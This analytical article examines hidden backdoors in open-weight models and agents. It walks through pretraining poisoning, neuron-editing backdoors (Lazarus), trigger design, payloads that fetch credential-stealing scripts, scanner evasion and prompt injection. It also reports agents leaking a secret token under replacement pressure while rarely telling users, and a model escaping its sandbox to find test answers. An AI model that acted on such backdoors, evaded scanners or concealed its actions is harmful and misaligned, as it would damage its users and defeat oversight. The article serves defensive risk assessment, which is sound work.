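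The harness, Pi, was unchanged and contained no malicious code, so an audit of it would have found nothing wrong. It executed the calls because they had the correct format. Goldberg gives no success rate either, and says only that the model behaved "(relatively) normally" without the trigger. A phrase that ordinary office workers might type is also a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because anyone testing the assistant could type it too.

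Both demonstrations used models so small that few people would choose them for serious work. They show that the method takes few resources, but leave open how well it works in a capable agent. Both companies also have products to promote. Kaplan's company, Origin, sells monitoring software, and he presents monitoring as the only defence left. Chaos Labs invites readers of Goldberg's post to sign up for news of a product it doesn't describe.

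### A backdoor planted through public web text

Kaplan and Goldberg altered finished models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an outsider could plant a harmful tool call much earlier, by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. The developer would then release the model without knowing it had a backdoor.

The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Most of the poisoned documents they tested looked like routine technical writing, such as a note about a software update, and stated as fact that a certain situation called for a certain command. The command would fetch a program from the attacker's address and run it. The researchers then trained the models to work as command-line agents, using only clean data.

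They compared two triggers. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a target company's name, in this case "anthropic". An employee would supply this trigger by mentioning one of the company's folders.

Hu and colleagues let each model answer every test prompt 32 times. They report two measures:

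- Pass@1 is the average share of answers that contain the harmful command.
- Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contains it.

| Model size | File path, Pass@1 | File path, Pass@32 | Rare marks, Pass@1 | Rare marks, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

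The paper's headline figure of about 92% is the Pass@32 result for the largest model and the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is appropriate because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get into a company somewhere, but the relevant figure for one employee making one request is 50.9%.

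The two measures together also reveal something about the prompts. If every prompt had the same 50.9% chance on each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for practically all of them:

1 − 0.491³² ≈ 100%.

The actual figure is lower, so some prompts hardly ever trigger the backdoor, while others must trigger it more than half the time. If a request hasn't triggered the backdoor, repeating it often won't either.

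The results also varied between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in their random starting point. An outside attacker can't repeat the training to get a better result.

Ordinary tests would not have exposed the models, which scored as well as clean ones on general knowledge and command-line tasks. Without a trigger, they produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of answers. Clean models never produced it, even with the trigger.

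Poisoning 0.1% of the training data took about 500,000 documents, and an outsider would have to supply far more text to reach 0.1% of the much larger datasets behind commercial models. With 2,500 documents and the rare marks, the 4-billion model still produced the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, but that result comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which roughly the same number of documents was enough regardless of the dataset's size, though for simpler payloads than a command.

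In the experiment, a program searched each of the model's answers for the command, but no harness ran it. Another language model judged that 98.5% of the commands for the file-path trigger would have worked. The experiment also tested single replies rather than the long sequences of steps that real agents go through. On a machine without an outbound connection, the command could not have fetched anything.

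Hu and colleagues are affiliated with Anthropic, its fellowship programme, and several universities and other organisations. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, but the finding doesn't make closed models look safer, because any company that trains on public web text is exposed to the same attack. The researchers also expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable.

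### Microsoft's altered coding agents

Microsoft has examined the case where somebody modifies a finished model and publishes the copy. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject, since it published the post under the label of Defender, its security software, and also sells coding assistants.

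*Kerkoporta*, a joint paper from Microsoft and Northeastern University that shares three authors with that post, measures such an attack in detail. Syros and colleagues altered two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, which run on ordinary hardware. The trigger was a keyword in something the agent read while working, such as a project file. In one example, the user asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes. The search result contains the keyword, and the model's next output includes a harmful tool call as well as the normal search. The final reply mentions only the notes.

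Unlike Hu and colleagues, they counted a trial as a success only if the harness executed the call and the call had its intended effect. They inserted the keyword into five popular open-source projects that the models hadn't seen during this training. The version that deletes the project succeeded in 84% of trials with the smaller model and 94% with the larger one. In nearly every configuration, the models never produced the payload without the keyword.

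The attacker doesn't know which harness a victim will use, so the researchers also tried harnesses that had played no part in the training examples:

| Harness | 4-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used to create the training examples) | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Codex expects commands in a different format, which probably explains the lower success there. Changing the harness therefore stops some attempts but is not a reliable defence. The researchers could also tie the backdoor to one harness, so that it worked only if the list of available tools included a particular tool. A security team that tested the model in a different harness from the one its developers use would have missed the backdoor.

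*Kerkoporta* claims that altered models can outperform the originals, which would give people a reason to download them. The altered 4-billion-parameter model did so on one of two benchmarks, where its score rose from 31.0% to 35.6%. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the original on both. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it fell from 54.3% to 47.3%. The paper narrows this gap to 59.2% against 57.9% by leaving out attempts that ran out of time, but the altered model ran out of time more often, and a user would notice that.

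Another weakness of the backdoor was that the model's written reasoning referred to the trigger before the harmful call. When the researchers removed these references from the training examples, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Anyone who read the reasoning would therefore have had a good chance of spotting this backdoor, although perhaps only after the harness had acted. Syros and colleagues suspect that the backdoor may work in larger models without these references.

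In other Microsoft experiments, a change of date or an error message could set off the payload instead of a keyword, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) and TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*.

### Instructions hidden in files

An agent running a model that was not trained to cause harm can do the same damage through prompt injection, by obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in something it reads. For example, a project's documentation might contain a sentence telling coding agents to copy the password file into their next report.

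Sometimes there isn't even an attacker, as when copied instructions for coding agents spread the invented package name "react-codeshift".

Files can also cause harm without the model making a mistake. StepSecurity, a security company, describes a June 2026 attack in which someone added configuration files to one of Microsoft's public repositories. The files made code run as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. The tool followed its own settings and the model didn't have to obey anything, so the incident isn't evidence of how often models follow hidden instructions.

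TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes AE Studio's test of a closely related failure in recent models. Nine coding agents had to fix a faulty pricing service while keeping a token secret. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents offered the solution, but only to those who first handed over the token and ran a setup script. The agents gave up the token in 15% of 181 runs and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary forums, the rates were 2% and 0%.

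Agents were more likely to run the script under pressure. Of those told that this was their last attempt before a replacement took over, 34% ran it, compared with 19% of the others.

The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials. TechRadar links this difference to price but gives no separate rates for the two open models. AE Studio's chief scientist expects open-weight models to remain harder to control. The test can't show whether these factors or others, such as model size or training, explain the difference. The agents were also responding to an open offer of help rather than a command hidden in a file. The 15% and 24% therefore roughly indicate how easily outside text can lead agents to break a rule, but they don't measure how often prompt injection succeeds against any open-weight model.

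Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, only 8 told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. An owner can therefore learn something by questioning an honest agent after a job. Questioning is less useful with a backdoored model, because an attacker could train it to deny what it did.

Prompt injection and a backdoor can look identical in a log. In both cases, the agent reads a file and then runs a command that nobody requested. The owner can often tell them apart by reading the file. An injected instruction has to describe the action in some form, but a backdoor's trigger can be ten punctuation marks or a folder name, because the action is stored in the weights. The owner can also give the same file to an unrelated model in an isolated copy of the system. If both models run the command, the cause is probably in the file. If only one does, the owner has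 reason to suspect its weights, though that model may just be more likely to follow instructions it finds in files.

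## What can a hidden behaviour achieve when nobody can command it?

A hidden behaviour can select its victim and timing without outside help, then weaken software or destroy files. But it has no command and control, the security term for exchanging messages with the attacker, so it suits sabotage much better than spying.

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker's program runs on the victim's machine and contacts a server every few minutes or hours to collect orders and send back the results. The server doesn't have to look suspicious. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes malware that used one of OpenAI's services for developers as its channel, so its messages went to a well-known company. The malware was a conventional program and didn't depend on altered model weights.

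### What the attacker loses without a connection

An attacker uses command and control for six tasks. Someone who trains or alters a model can prepare for some of them before releasing the weights.

| What a connection provides | What the weights can offer instead | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | A trigger such as an organisation's name | The chance to pick someone new or spare an accidental match |
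| Timing | A trigger such as a date or an error message | Control over when the condition occurs, or whether it ever does |
| New instructions | Prepared actions, which a capable model can fit to the situation | The ability to set a new aim |
| Feedback | Results that the harness returns to the model | Any report of success, failure or discovery |
| Stolen data | Nothing | The data |
| A way to stop | An end condition, such as a date | The power to call the action off |

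An altered agent can respond to feedback that the attacker never sees. If it fails to delete a folder, for example, it receives the error message and can try another command.

Suppose an attacker alters a coding model to delete a rival's project files. If the rival switches to another model a week later, the attacker may wait for years without learning why nothing happened. The attacker also won't learn if the deletion works but the rival restores everything from a backup within an hour.

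### Company names and error messages as triggers

A model's weights contain no clock and no record of who is using them, so a trigger has to appear in the text the model receives. For an agent, that text includes the user's request, file names, dates in logs and the output of every command it runs.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that select a target from triggers that select a moment. In its targeting example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing test in a repository called acme-corp/payments, and the repository's name sets off the payload before any work begins. In its timing example, the request is ordinary, and the payload follows only when a command's output mentions a production database. The attacker doesn't have to send the victim anything in either case.

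The researchers, who all work at Microsoft, call their method Lazarus. It alters fewer than ten neurons, which are small units of the network with their own weights. The method uses dormant neurons, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions, and assigns one to each token of the payload. If h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, a neuron's activation is

a(h) = silu(g · h) × (u · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

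Here g and u are two lists of the neuron's weights, and a third list determines which tokens the neuron makes more likely. In the simplest version of Lazarus, g and u are equal, so the activation is about 100 when g · h is 10 and about 0.005 when g · h is −10. An altered neuron can therefore force its token after the trigger and have almost no effect on other text.

In the main tests, the payload was a command that printed a short, harmless message. The table gives results for triggers that appeared while the agent was working.

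| Model | Neurons altered | Training examples | Triggered recordings in which the model predicted the full payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The researchers got these percentages by checking which tokens the altered model would predict at each point in recorded sessions. They mostly didn't let the model act freely, so the percentages are not success rates for complete attacks. In a live demonstration that TechRadar describes, one of the researchers altered ten neurons in Nemotron and asked the agent to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

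The trigger determines how the damage would spread. An error as common as "connection refused" would set off the payload on many users' machines within days, so an attacker couldn't use it to single out one company. The name of that company's production database would be far more selective, but the attacker would have to know it beforehand.

A payload triggered by a date would go off in many places at about the same time. Microsoft's blog post, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, gives the example of an agent that runs an attacker's code "once the clock passes midnight into 2027". A tester could set a computer's clock forward to check for this, since waiting for the date would not work as a test. The agent would also have to encounter the new date in the text it reads, so nothing would happen at midnight if its files and logs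 contain no dates.

### Wrong targets and early discovery

Without a live connection, an attacker can't inspect a machine before the hidden behaviour runs, so the wrong text may trigger it. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft found that part of a trigger, or an approximate version of it, can activate a backdoor. A payload meant for Acme Payments might therefore run at another firm called Acme.

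In the Lazarus tests, Nemotron never produced the payload in 2,169 recordings without the trigger, for the triggers that appeared during the agent's work. But that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Over a million similar sessions, that rate would mean up to about 1,400 accidental payloads. Any one of them could reveal the backdoor, and the attacker couldn't stop the rest.

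The owner may also find the alteration before the trigger appears. Lazarus changes a few weights by a large amount, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons altered this way and does not need the original model. It flagged 32 of 35 altered models and 3 of 31 clean ones. The researchers also asked two leading commercial models to inspect the weights directly. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the altered models but gave no verdict on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the altered models and wrongly declared another 41% of them clean.

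A detector with this rate of false alarms would be hard to use on a large site. If one model in 1,000 were altered, a scan of 1,000 models would flag about 97 clean ones and probably the altered one. The test was also limited to altered models that were versions of Lazarus, built on three base models. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that catching experimental modifications doesn't prove a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Help Net Security reports that comparing a model's file with the original weights is more reliable, if the owner has them.

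An attacker using ordinary malware can suspect discovery when machines stop responding, and switch to something else. An attacker who had altered a model's weights would not get this warning, because they would hear nothing whether the owner had deleted the model or was still using it every day.

### How far can the action adapt?

Lazarus can't adapt its payload, because each altered neuron promotes one chosen token. This is a problem because harnesses use different command formats. Zeng and colleagues tried to train one set of altered neurons to produce the same command in several formats. Qwen predicted the complete command in 75% of triggered recordings with one harness, 26% with another, and 40% with a harness absent from the training examples. The command in this test deleted a decoy folder, which an agent can do without a network connection.

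Fine-tuning can teach a model a general kind of action instead of a fixed string. The Sleeper Agents model described earlier wrote insecure code for whatever the user requested, so the flaw had to suit the program. Similarly, an agent trained to weaken projects could switch off a certificate check in one and loosen file permissions in another. It could do this without the attacker's advice because each project's files would contain the information it needed.

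There is little evidence on how well this would work over a long task. Kaplan's and Goldberg's agents, like those in *Kerkoporta*, carried out actions their trainers had specified in advance. Giving a model more freedom would probably also make its behaviour less predictable. An attacker can test a fixed command before release, but a model with a broad aim might choose a conspicuous action or a harmless one, and nobody could correct it.

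An attacker cannot change the behaviour's aim once the model is deployed. If they train a model in 2026 to damage a company's payment system and the company sells that business in 2027, the behaviour may harm the new owner. If merger documents later appear in a folder the model can read, the attacker cannot tell it to copy those instead.

### A stored web address brings the attacker back

Most of these limits disappear if the payload fetches further instructions from the internet. A command that downloads and runs a script takes only a few tokens, but the script can be any length and the attacker can rewrite it at any time.

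ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* tested this in October 2026. The company, which sells security testing, altered a Qwen model with about seven billion weights and connected it to OpenAI's Codex harness. When the user's message contained the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot", the model requested a command that downloaded and ran a script from GitHub, the code-hosting site. The script copied project credentials to a server the company controlled.

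The payload appeared in all 50 tests with the trigger, which means a true rate of at least 94% at 95% confidence. In all 50 tests without it, the model made the correct tool call. Training took about two and a half hours and cost about $8, and the whole project cost less than $50. In an earlier test on a smaller model with a simpler set of tools, 15 altered examples out of 1,500 produced the payload in 75% to 98% of triggered prompts across three training runs.

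The stored address restores most of what the attacker had lost:

- The attacker can give new instructions by replacing the script, without touching the weights. ProjectDiscovery compares this to staging, in which a small piece of malware fetches a larger one.
- The script's first action is to report the computer's name and the user's account name, so the attacker learns that the trigger has worked and where.
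- The stolen credentials leave the machine in the same run.
- Removing the script stops further damage, even though the model will keep requesting it.

Timing still depends partly on the trigger. The attacker can't contact the machine until the phrase appears, and an employee wouldn't type "bonsoir, Elliot" by accident. ProjectDiscovery points out that an attacker could choose a customer's name or a future date instead. The script could also install ordinary malware that stays in contact with the attacker, who would then no longer need the model.

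The address is also a weakness for the attacker. If an investigator finds it in a log, GitHub can remove the file, and the hidden behaviour becomes harmless in every copy of the model because the weights contain no other address. If the attacker uses a private domain and lets the registration lapse, a stranger can register it and take control of the altered models, much as slopsquatters register package names that models invent.

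ProjectDiscovery put "abliterated" models in its title because wanting one is a common reason to download altered weights. Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. People who want such a model expect its weights to differ from the original, so a difference wouldn't alarm them.

On a machine without an outbound connection, the download fails and the attacker gains nothing. The live Lazarus demonstration has the same limit. But both actions need only one successful connection, so they could still work on a laptop that is offline most of the time.

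### Documents, chatbots and other indirect paths

An attacker might also use the ordinary flow of work to and from an offline machine to send instructions in or get information out, though usually slowly and with little control.

An attacker can send commands to an offline model through the documents it reads. A company that screens job applications with a self-hosted model will feed it whatever applicants send. An attacker who has altered the model could give it eight hidden actions, each triggered by a different harmless-looking phrase, and choose one by putting its phrase in a CV. Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, the CV wouldn't have to contain the instruction itself.

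NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows that a planted file can redirect an unaltered agent whose internet access is off. In a simulated project, NVIDIA's security team used a malicious code library that checked whether it was running inside Codex. If so, it wrote a file with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of a malicious library, which can already run code. That is a fair objection to calling the attack a new kind of break-in, but an outsider's instructions still reached an agent that could not go online.

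A public chatbot lets an attacker send text to the model and read its replies. Suppose a bank runs an altered model on its own server and uses it to answer questions on its website. The attacker can pose as a customer, type the trigger, and tell from the answer whether the bank uses the altered weights. If the chatbot can search internal documents, a hidden behaviour could make it reveal passages that it would normally withhold. The bank's network monitor would record only a reply to a customer. The Ollama machines that SentinelLABS and Censys found open to the internet may allow the same kind of questioning.

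The chatbot can reveal only what its software puts into the prompt or what the weights already contain. It can't reveal employees' private conversations with another copy of the model, because a model's weights don't change while it runs.

Fine-tuning does change the weights, and a hidden behaviour can make the model reveal the data used to fine-tune it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who plants a backdoor in a model before releasing it. Another company fine-tunes the model on private examples and offers it to customers. The original developer then uses a secret instruction to make the model repeat the questions from those examples. The researchers recovered 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly in a realistic setting, and 94.9% in one more favourable to the attacker.

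This is the closest that weights alone come to stealing data without their own network connection. It works only if the owner fine-tunes the model on something valuable and then lets the attacker query it. The attacker can't do that if the company keeps the fine-tuned model inside an isolated network.

A behaviour may also pass from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also became fond of owls, even though the lists contained no reference to owls. A firm that uses an altered model to generate training data could therefore pass a similar bias to a model it later deploys somewhere more exposed.

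The effect largely depended on both models having the same starting weights, so it wouldn't spread freely between model families. It also passes on a tendency rather than the firm's documents. A fondness for owls is always active, so the result doesn't show whether a backdoor with a rare trigger would survive the transfer.

Code offers the most practical return path, because people write most programs to use them somewhere. The malicious code that BadSeek added to web pages referred to an outside domain, according to SoylentNews. If a developer publishes a page that loads a script from such a domain, each visitor's browser contacts the attacker's server, usually revealing the site's address. The attacker can then change what the script does to later visitors, even if the model wrote the page on a machine that has never been online.

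A flaw that contains no address is harder to notice, but the attacker has to find the programs that have it. In the earlier calculation, a five-percentage-point increase in the flaw rate added 500 insecure programs for every 10,000 triggered ones. If one in ten of those ends up on the internet and the attacker finds one in five of the programs that do, they can break into ten. The attacker doesn't choose which ten, and all of them may be hobby projects. A break-in gives the attacker a live connection to the server that runs the program, not to the machine where the model wrote it.

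### Logic bombs and Stuxnet

For decades, programmers have planted code that acts without further orders. A logic bomb, for example, does damage when a condition is met, often when a set date arrives. Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the financial firm UBS PaineWebber, resigned in February 2002 after a dispute over his bonus. On March 4, code he had left behind began deleting files on more than 1,000 of the company's computers. Repairs cost over $3 million, and a court later sentenced Duronio to eight years and one month in prison.

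Duronio no longer had access to the network, but he could still profit from the attack because he had bought options that would pay out if the share price of UBS's parent company fell. He could also have judged the attack's effect from the share price, without any connection to the computers. The price didn't fall as he had hoped, and he couldn't adjust the attack.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage on isolated machines. It damaged centrifuges, which spin fast to enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) explain in Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that it spread through USB sticks and local networks, then looked for a particular industrial control system. It changed the speed of motors only if it found equipment from two specific makers running within a certain range of speeds. Meanwhile, it replayed earlier readings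 so the operators' screens looked normal.

Stuxnet had command-and-control servers, and infected machines could pass updates to one another. But its makers expected the target computers to have no internet access, so they put everything the sabotage required into the worm. An attacker who alters a model for an isolated user likewise has to put everything the attack requires into the model.

The comparison with a backdoored model breaks down in several places:

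- Duronio's code and Stuxnet were programs that ran by themselves. A model's output needs a harness or a person to act on it.
- Stuxnet copied itself from machine to machine. Weights stay where they are until somebody copies them.
- A program can test a condition exactly, such as a date or a motor's speed. A model responds to text with some probability, and similar text may produce the same response.
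- Stuxnet's makers knew their target's equipment in great detail. Someone who publishes altered weights usually doesn't know the buyer's harness, permissions or backups.
- Analysts could take Stuxnet apart and establish which equipment it was designed to attack. Nobody can read an aim out of a model's weights with similar precision.

Only the last of these helps the person who alters a model. The others suggest that a precise operation on the scale of Stuxnet would be very hard to carry out by altering weights alone. A hidden behaviour is more like a logic bomb, especially in an agent that already has permission to delete files.

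### Which aims suit it?

A hidden behaviour that nobody can command is well suited to making many programs slightly less secure. The attacker doesn't need to know which programs contain the flaw, and can search for them later. A state that expects a conflict in ten years might accept the delay, but a criminal who needs money this month would not, and other criminals could find the same flaws first.

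Slanted advice has similar advantages. In the earlier example, each firm that followed the advice would give Northgate a contract, so the supplier could tell from its own order book that the advice was working, without any report from the model.

A hidden behaviour can also cause delayed disruption if the exact timing matters little or the attacker knows it in advance. An agent could delete projects or corrupt records after a certain date, and the attacker might read about the results in the news. But an attacker who wants to threaten first and strike only if the victim refuses to pay needs a way to cancel the attack, which the weights don't provide.

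An agent can steal data in a single step only if it has an outbound connection, as Kaplan's and ProjectDiscovery's demonstrations showed. The attacker has to decide beforehand what is worth taking. Passwords are easy to specify because they tend to be in the same places on every machine, but a company's most valuable secret is much harder to describe a year before the model has access to it.

Even then, interactive spying would work poorly unless the stolen passwords or a downloaded script gave the attacker a live connection. A spy chooses each request based on the last answer. They might ask for a list of folders, read a few documents, notice an unfamiliar name and then ask for everything that mentions it. With an isolated model, the attacker would have to put each request in a document that somebody happens to load, then wait for somebody to publish work containing the answer. The first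 reply could easily take months, which is too late for an attacker who wants a rival's lowest price before Friday's negotiation.

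## Has a released model been caught doing any of this on purpose?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly planting a harmful behaviour in the weights of a widely used model. When Microsoft published Lazarus, its method of planting a backdoor by altering a few neurons, it said it had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security. That statement covers only one method, which had just become public. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any government gives its AI companies a ready-made backdoor to build in, and found none.

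### Real attacks and real backdoors

Attackers have used model files against real people, and researchers have built working backdoors. The known cases don't combine the two.

| Kind of case | Example | Outside the laboratory? | Hidden harm in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | Pickle files that open a reverse shell | Yes | No, the harm is in code packed with them |
| Exploited defect | Malware under a package name that a model had invented | Yes | No |
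| Altered copy | PoisonGPT | Yes, as a public demonstration | Yes |
| Laboratory backdoor | Lazarus, *Kerkoporta*, Sleeper Agents | No | Yes |
| Official censorship | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Deliberate, but often visible |
| Unplanned misbehaviour | OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Yes | No sign that anyone planted it |

News reports often use "malicious model" for both malicious files and backdoored models. Microsoft separates the two because malware scanners can search a file for harmful code, but a backdoored model contains none. The malicious pickle files described earlier were real attacks, but they don't show that anyone has trained a model to harm its users.

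PoisonGPT, the altered model mentioned earlier, comes closest to such a copy in circulation. The company Mithril Security published it in 2023, and Zeng and colleagues note that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Kaplan lets visitors to his web page run his backdoored model in their browsers, with a dummy email tool. Both were open demonstrations, but an attacker could upload a similar copy without disclosing that it had been altered.

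DeepSeek's censorship is the clearest known case of a government's requirements affecting the output of a self-hosted model. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values". According to Kaplan, developers give regulators lists of blocked keywords and test questions, and regulators test the model before release. The Chinese state can therefore already influence a model before anyone downloads it. But the rules are public, and no evidence shows that regulators have used this process to demand insecure code or harmful tool calls.

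Models can also misbehave without anyone planning it. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes a test in which Moonshot's model used a gap in its isolation to look up the answers online. The testers called this "specification gaming".

### What the US evaluations tested

The US government's CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models. For its 2025 report on DeepSeek, it ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic, so the results apply to self-hosted copies. NIST's summary of the main findings covers performance, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and political narratives, but doesn't mention a search for backdoors.

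In hijacking tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. This doesn't show that the model harms users on purpose, because hijacking, as CAISI explains, is another name for prompt injection, in which the instructions come from outside the model. A model with no hidden malicious behavior can fail such a test because it is easily tricked, and passing doesn't rule out a backdoor.

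CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more encouraging. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which worked. CAISI would probably have missed a backdoor triggered only by a particular company's name, because it had no reason to include that name in the test. The assessment also covers general ability, cyber skills and refusals, but none of its benchmarks tests for hidden triggers.

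CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, later tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. This test measures what an attacker could do with the model, not whether the model might harm its owner.

These evaluations therefore neither accuse Chinese developers of planting backdoors nor clear them.

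### How much is the lack of cases worth?

The answer depends on how likely investigators were to expose a planted behaviour if it existed. Suppose someone initially puts the probability that a popular model has a backdoor at 5%. Let d be the chance that investigators would have exposed such a backdoor by now. If they haven't, the probability falls to

0.05 × (1 − d) / [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95].

Suppose also that people use the model in 100 million sessions and the trigger appears in one session in ten million. The payload then runs ten times. If investigators trace each incident to the weights with a probability of 1%,

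d = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%,

and the probability of a backdoor falls only to about 4.5%. With a trigger a hundred times as common, the payload would run 1,000 times. Investigators would then almost certainly trace at least one incident, and the lack of a known case would make a backdoor very unlikely.

The most popular models therefore probably don't have a conspicuous harmful behaviour that ordinary users often trigger. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence against a trigger aimed at one company. It is even weaker evidence against deliberately insecure code, because an investigator who finds a common flaw has little reason to suspect the model's weights. Less popular models and modified copies also have fewer users who might notice a problem.

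Better scanning would raise d, but published scanner tests mostly use backdoors that researchers built. For instance, Microsoft tested its trigger-phrase scanner on 47 deliberately backdoored models, according to AI News.

An attacker can make a backdoor inactive during the scan. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a laboratory backdoor for image-recognition models that works only after the user adapts the model to a new task. The trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same as for a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Two of the six published defences tested rated all six poisoned models as clean. Language models may behave differently, but their owners often adapt them too, so a scan of the downloaded file may miss a backdoor that adaptation would activate.

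Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice. Kaplan cites theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that machine-learning models can contain backdoors that even someone with full access to the weights can't detect. He cautions that it isn't yet clear how far the result applies.

A suspected backdoor in encryption software shows that evidence of intent can take years to emerge. In 2006, NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. Evidence that this was deliberate came only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Kaplan uses the case as a precedent for AI but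 says he isn't claiming all of it is definitively confirmed.

Researchers could investigate Dual_EC_DRBG more easily than a language model because they could point to the suspicious constants and prove mathematically how a backdoor would work. Even so, the leaked documents came six years after that proof.

### Would an attacker choose the weights?

One altered model can reach everyone who downloads it, and altering a model is cheap. Paxton-Fear's demonstration cost less than $100. Altering a model may also take less expertise than before, because according to Zeng and colleagues, the core idea of Lazarus came from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026.

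But an attacker who publishes weights can't withdraw them, and the trigger may appear on the wrong person's machine. Every copy also preserves the evidence, and rivals and security agencies can re-examine theirs years later with better scanners. A company that runs a hosted service, by contrast, can give one customer an altered model for a day and then delete it.

These costs vary with who the attacker is:

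| | Developer | State that compels a developer | Third party who republishes altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the weights | Everyone who uses the official release | Everyone who uses the official release | People who choose that copy |
| Cost of exposure | Possibly the whole business | Distrust of the country's other models | Often just an account |
| Comparison with a clean original | Usually impossible for outsiders | Usually impossible for outsiders | Possible if the original is public |
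| Simpler alternative | Collect data through its own app | Demand data from the company's app | Upload a file that runs malware |

A developer has the most to lose from a proven backdoor, which would threaten its market share. Chinese AI companies have said that market share matters more to them than near-term revenue, according to ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*. A developer that wants people's documents can also get many of them through its hosted service, without needing a trigger or a stranger's email tool.

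A state may care less about one company's income and might accept losing it to harm an enemy's military supplier. It could also wait years for the trigger to appear. But the state would have to involve some of the company's staff, any of whom could reveal the plan. Exposure would also give other countries a reason to ban all of that state's models. The legal power to compel a company makes such an order possible, but it isn't evidence that any state has given one.

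A third party who uploads an altered copy of a model risks little and can open a new account after being caught. But they have to persuade people to download the copy, and anyone with the original can compare the two. An attacker could solve the first problem by breaking into a trusted developer's account or storage, which Help Net Security lists among the ways to get at a model's weights. A dishonest employee could do the same from inside. In either case, the altered model would appear under the developer's name, and the developer would take the blame.

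Of the three, a third party seems most likely to try, because it has little to lose if exposed. A malicious file is still a more direct way to attack most people, since it doesn't depend on a trigger. Microsoft reports that most malicious use of AI it observes involves producing text, code or media. That finding covers attackers who use models as tools, so it only weakly suggests that they find tampering with models less worthwhile.

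### Are precautions justified without a confirmed case?

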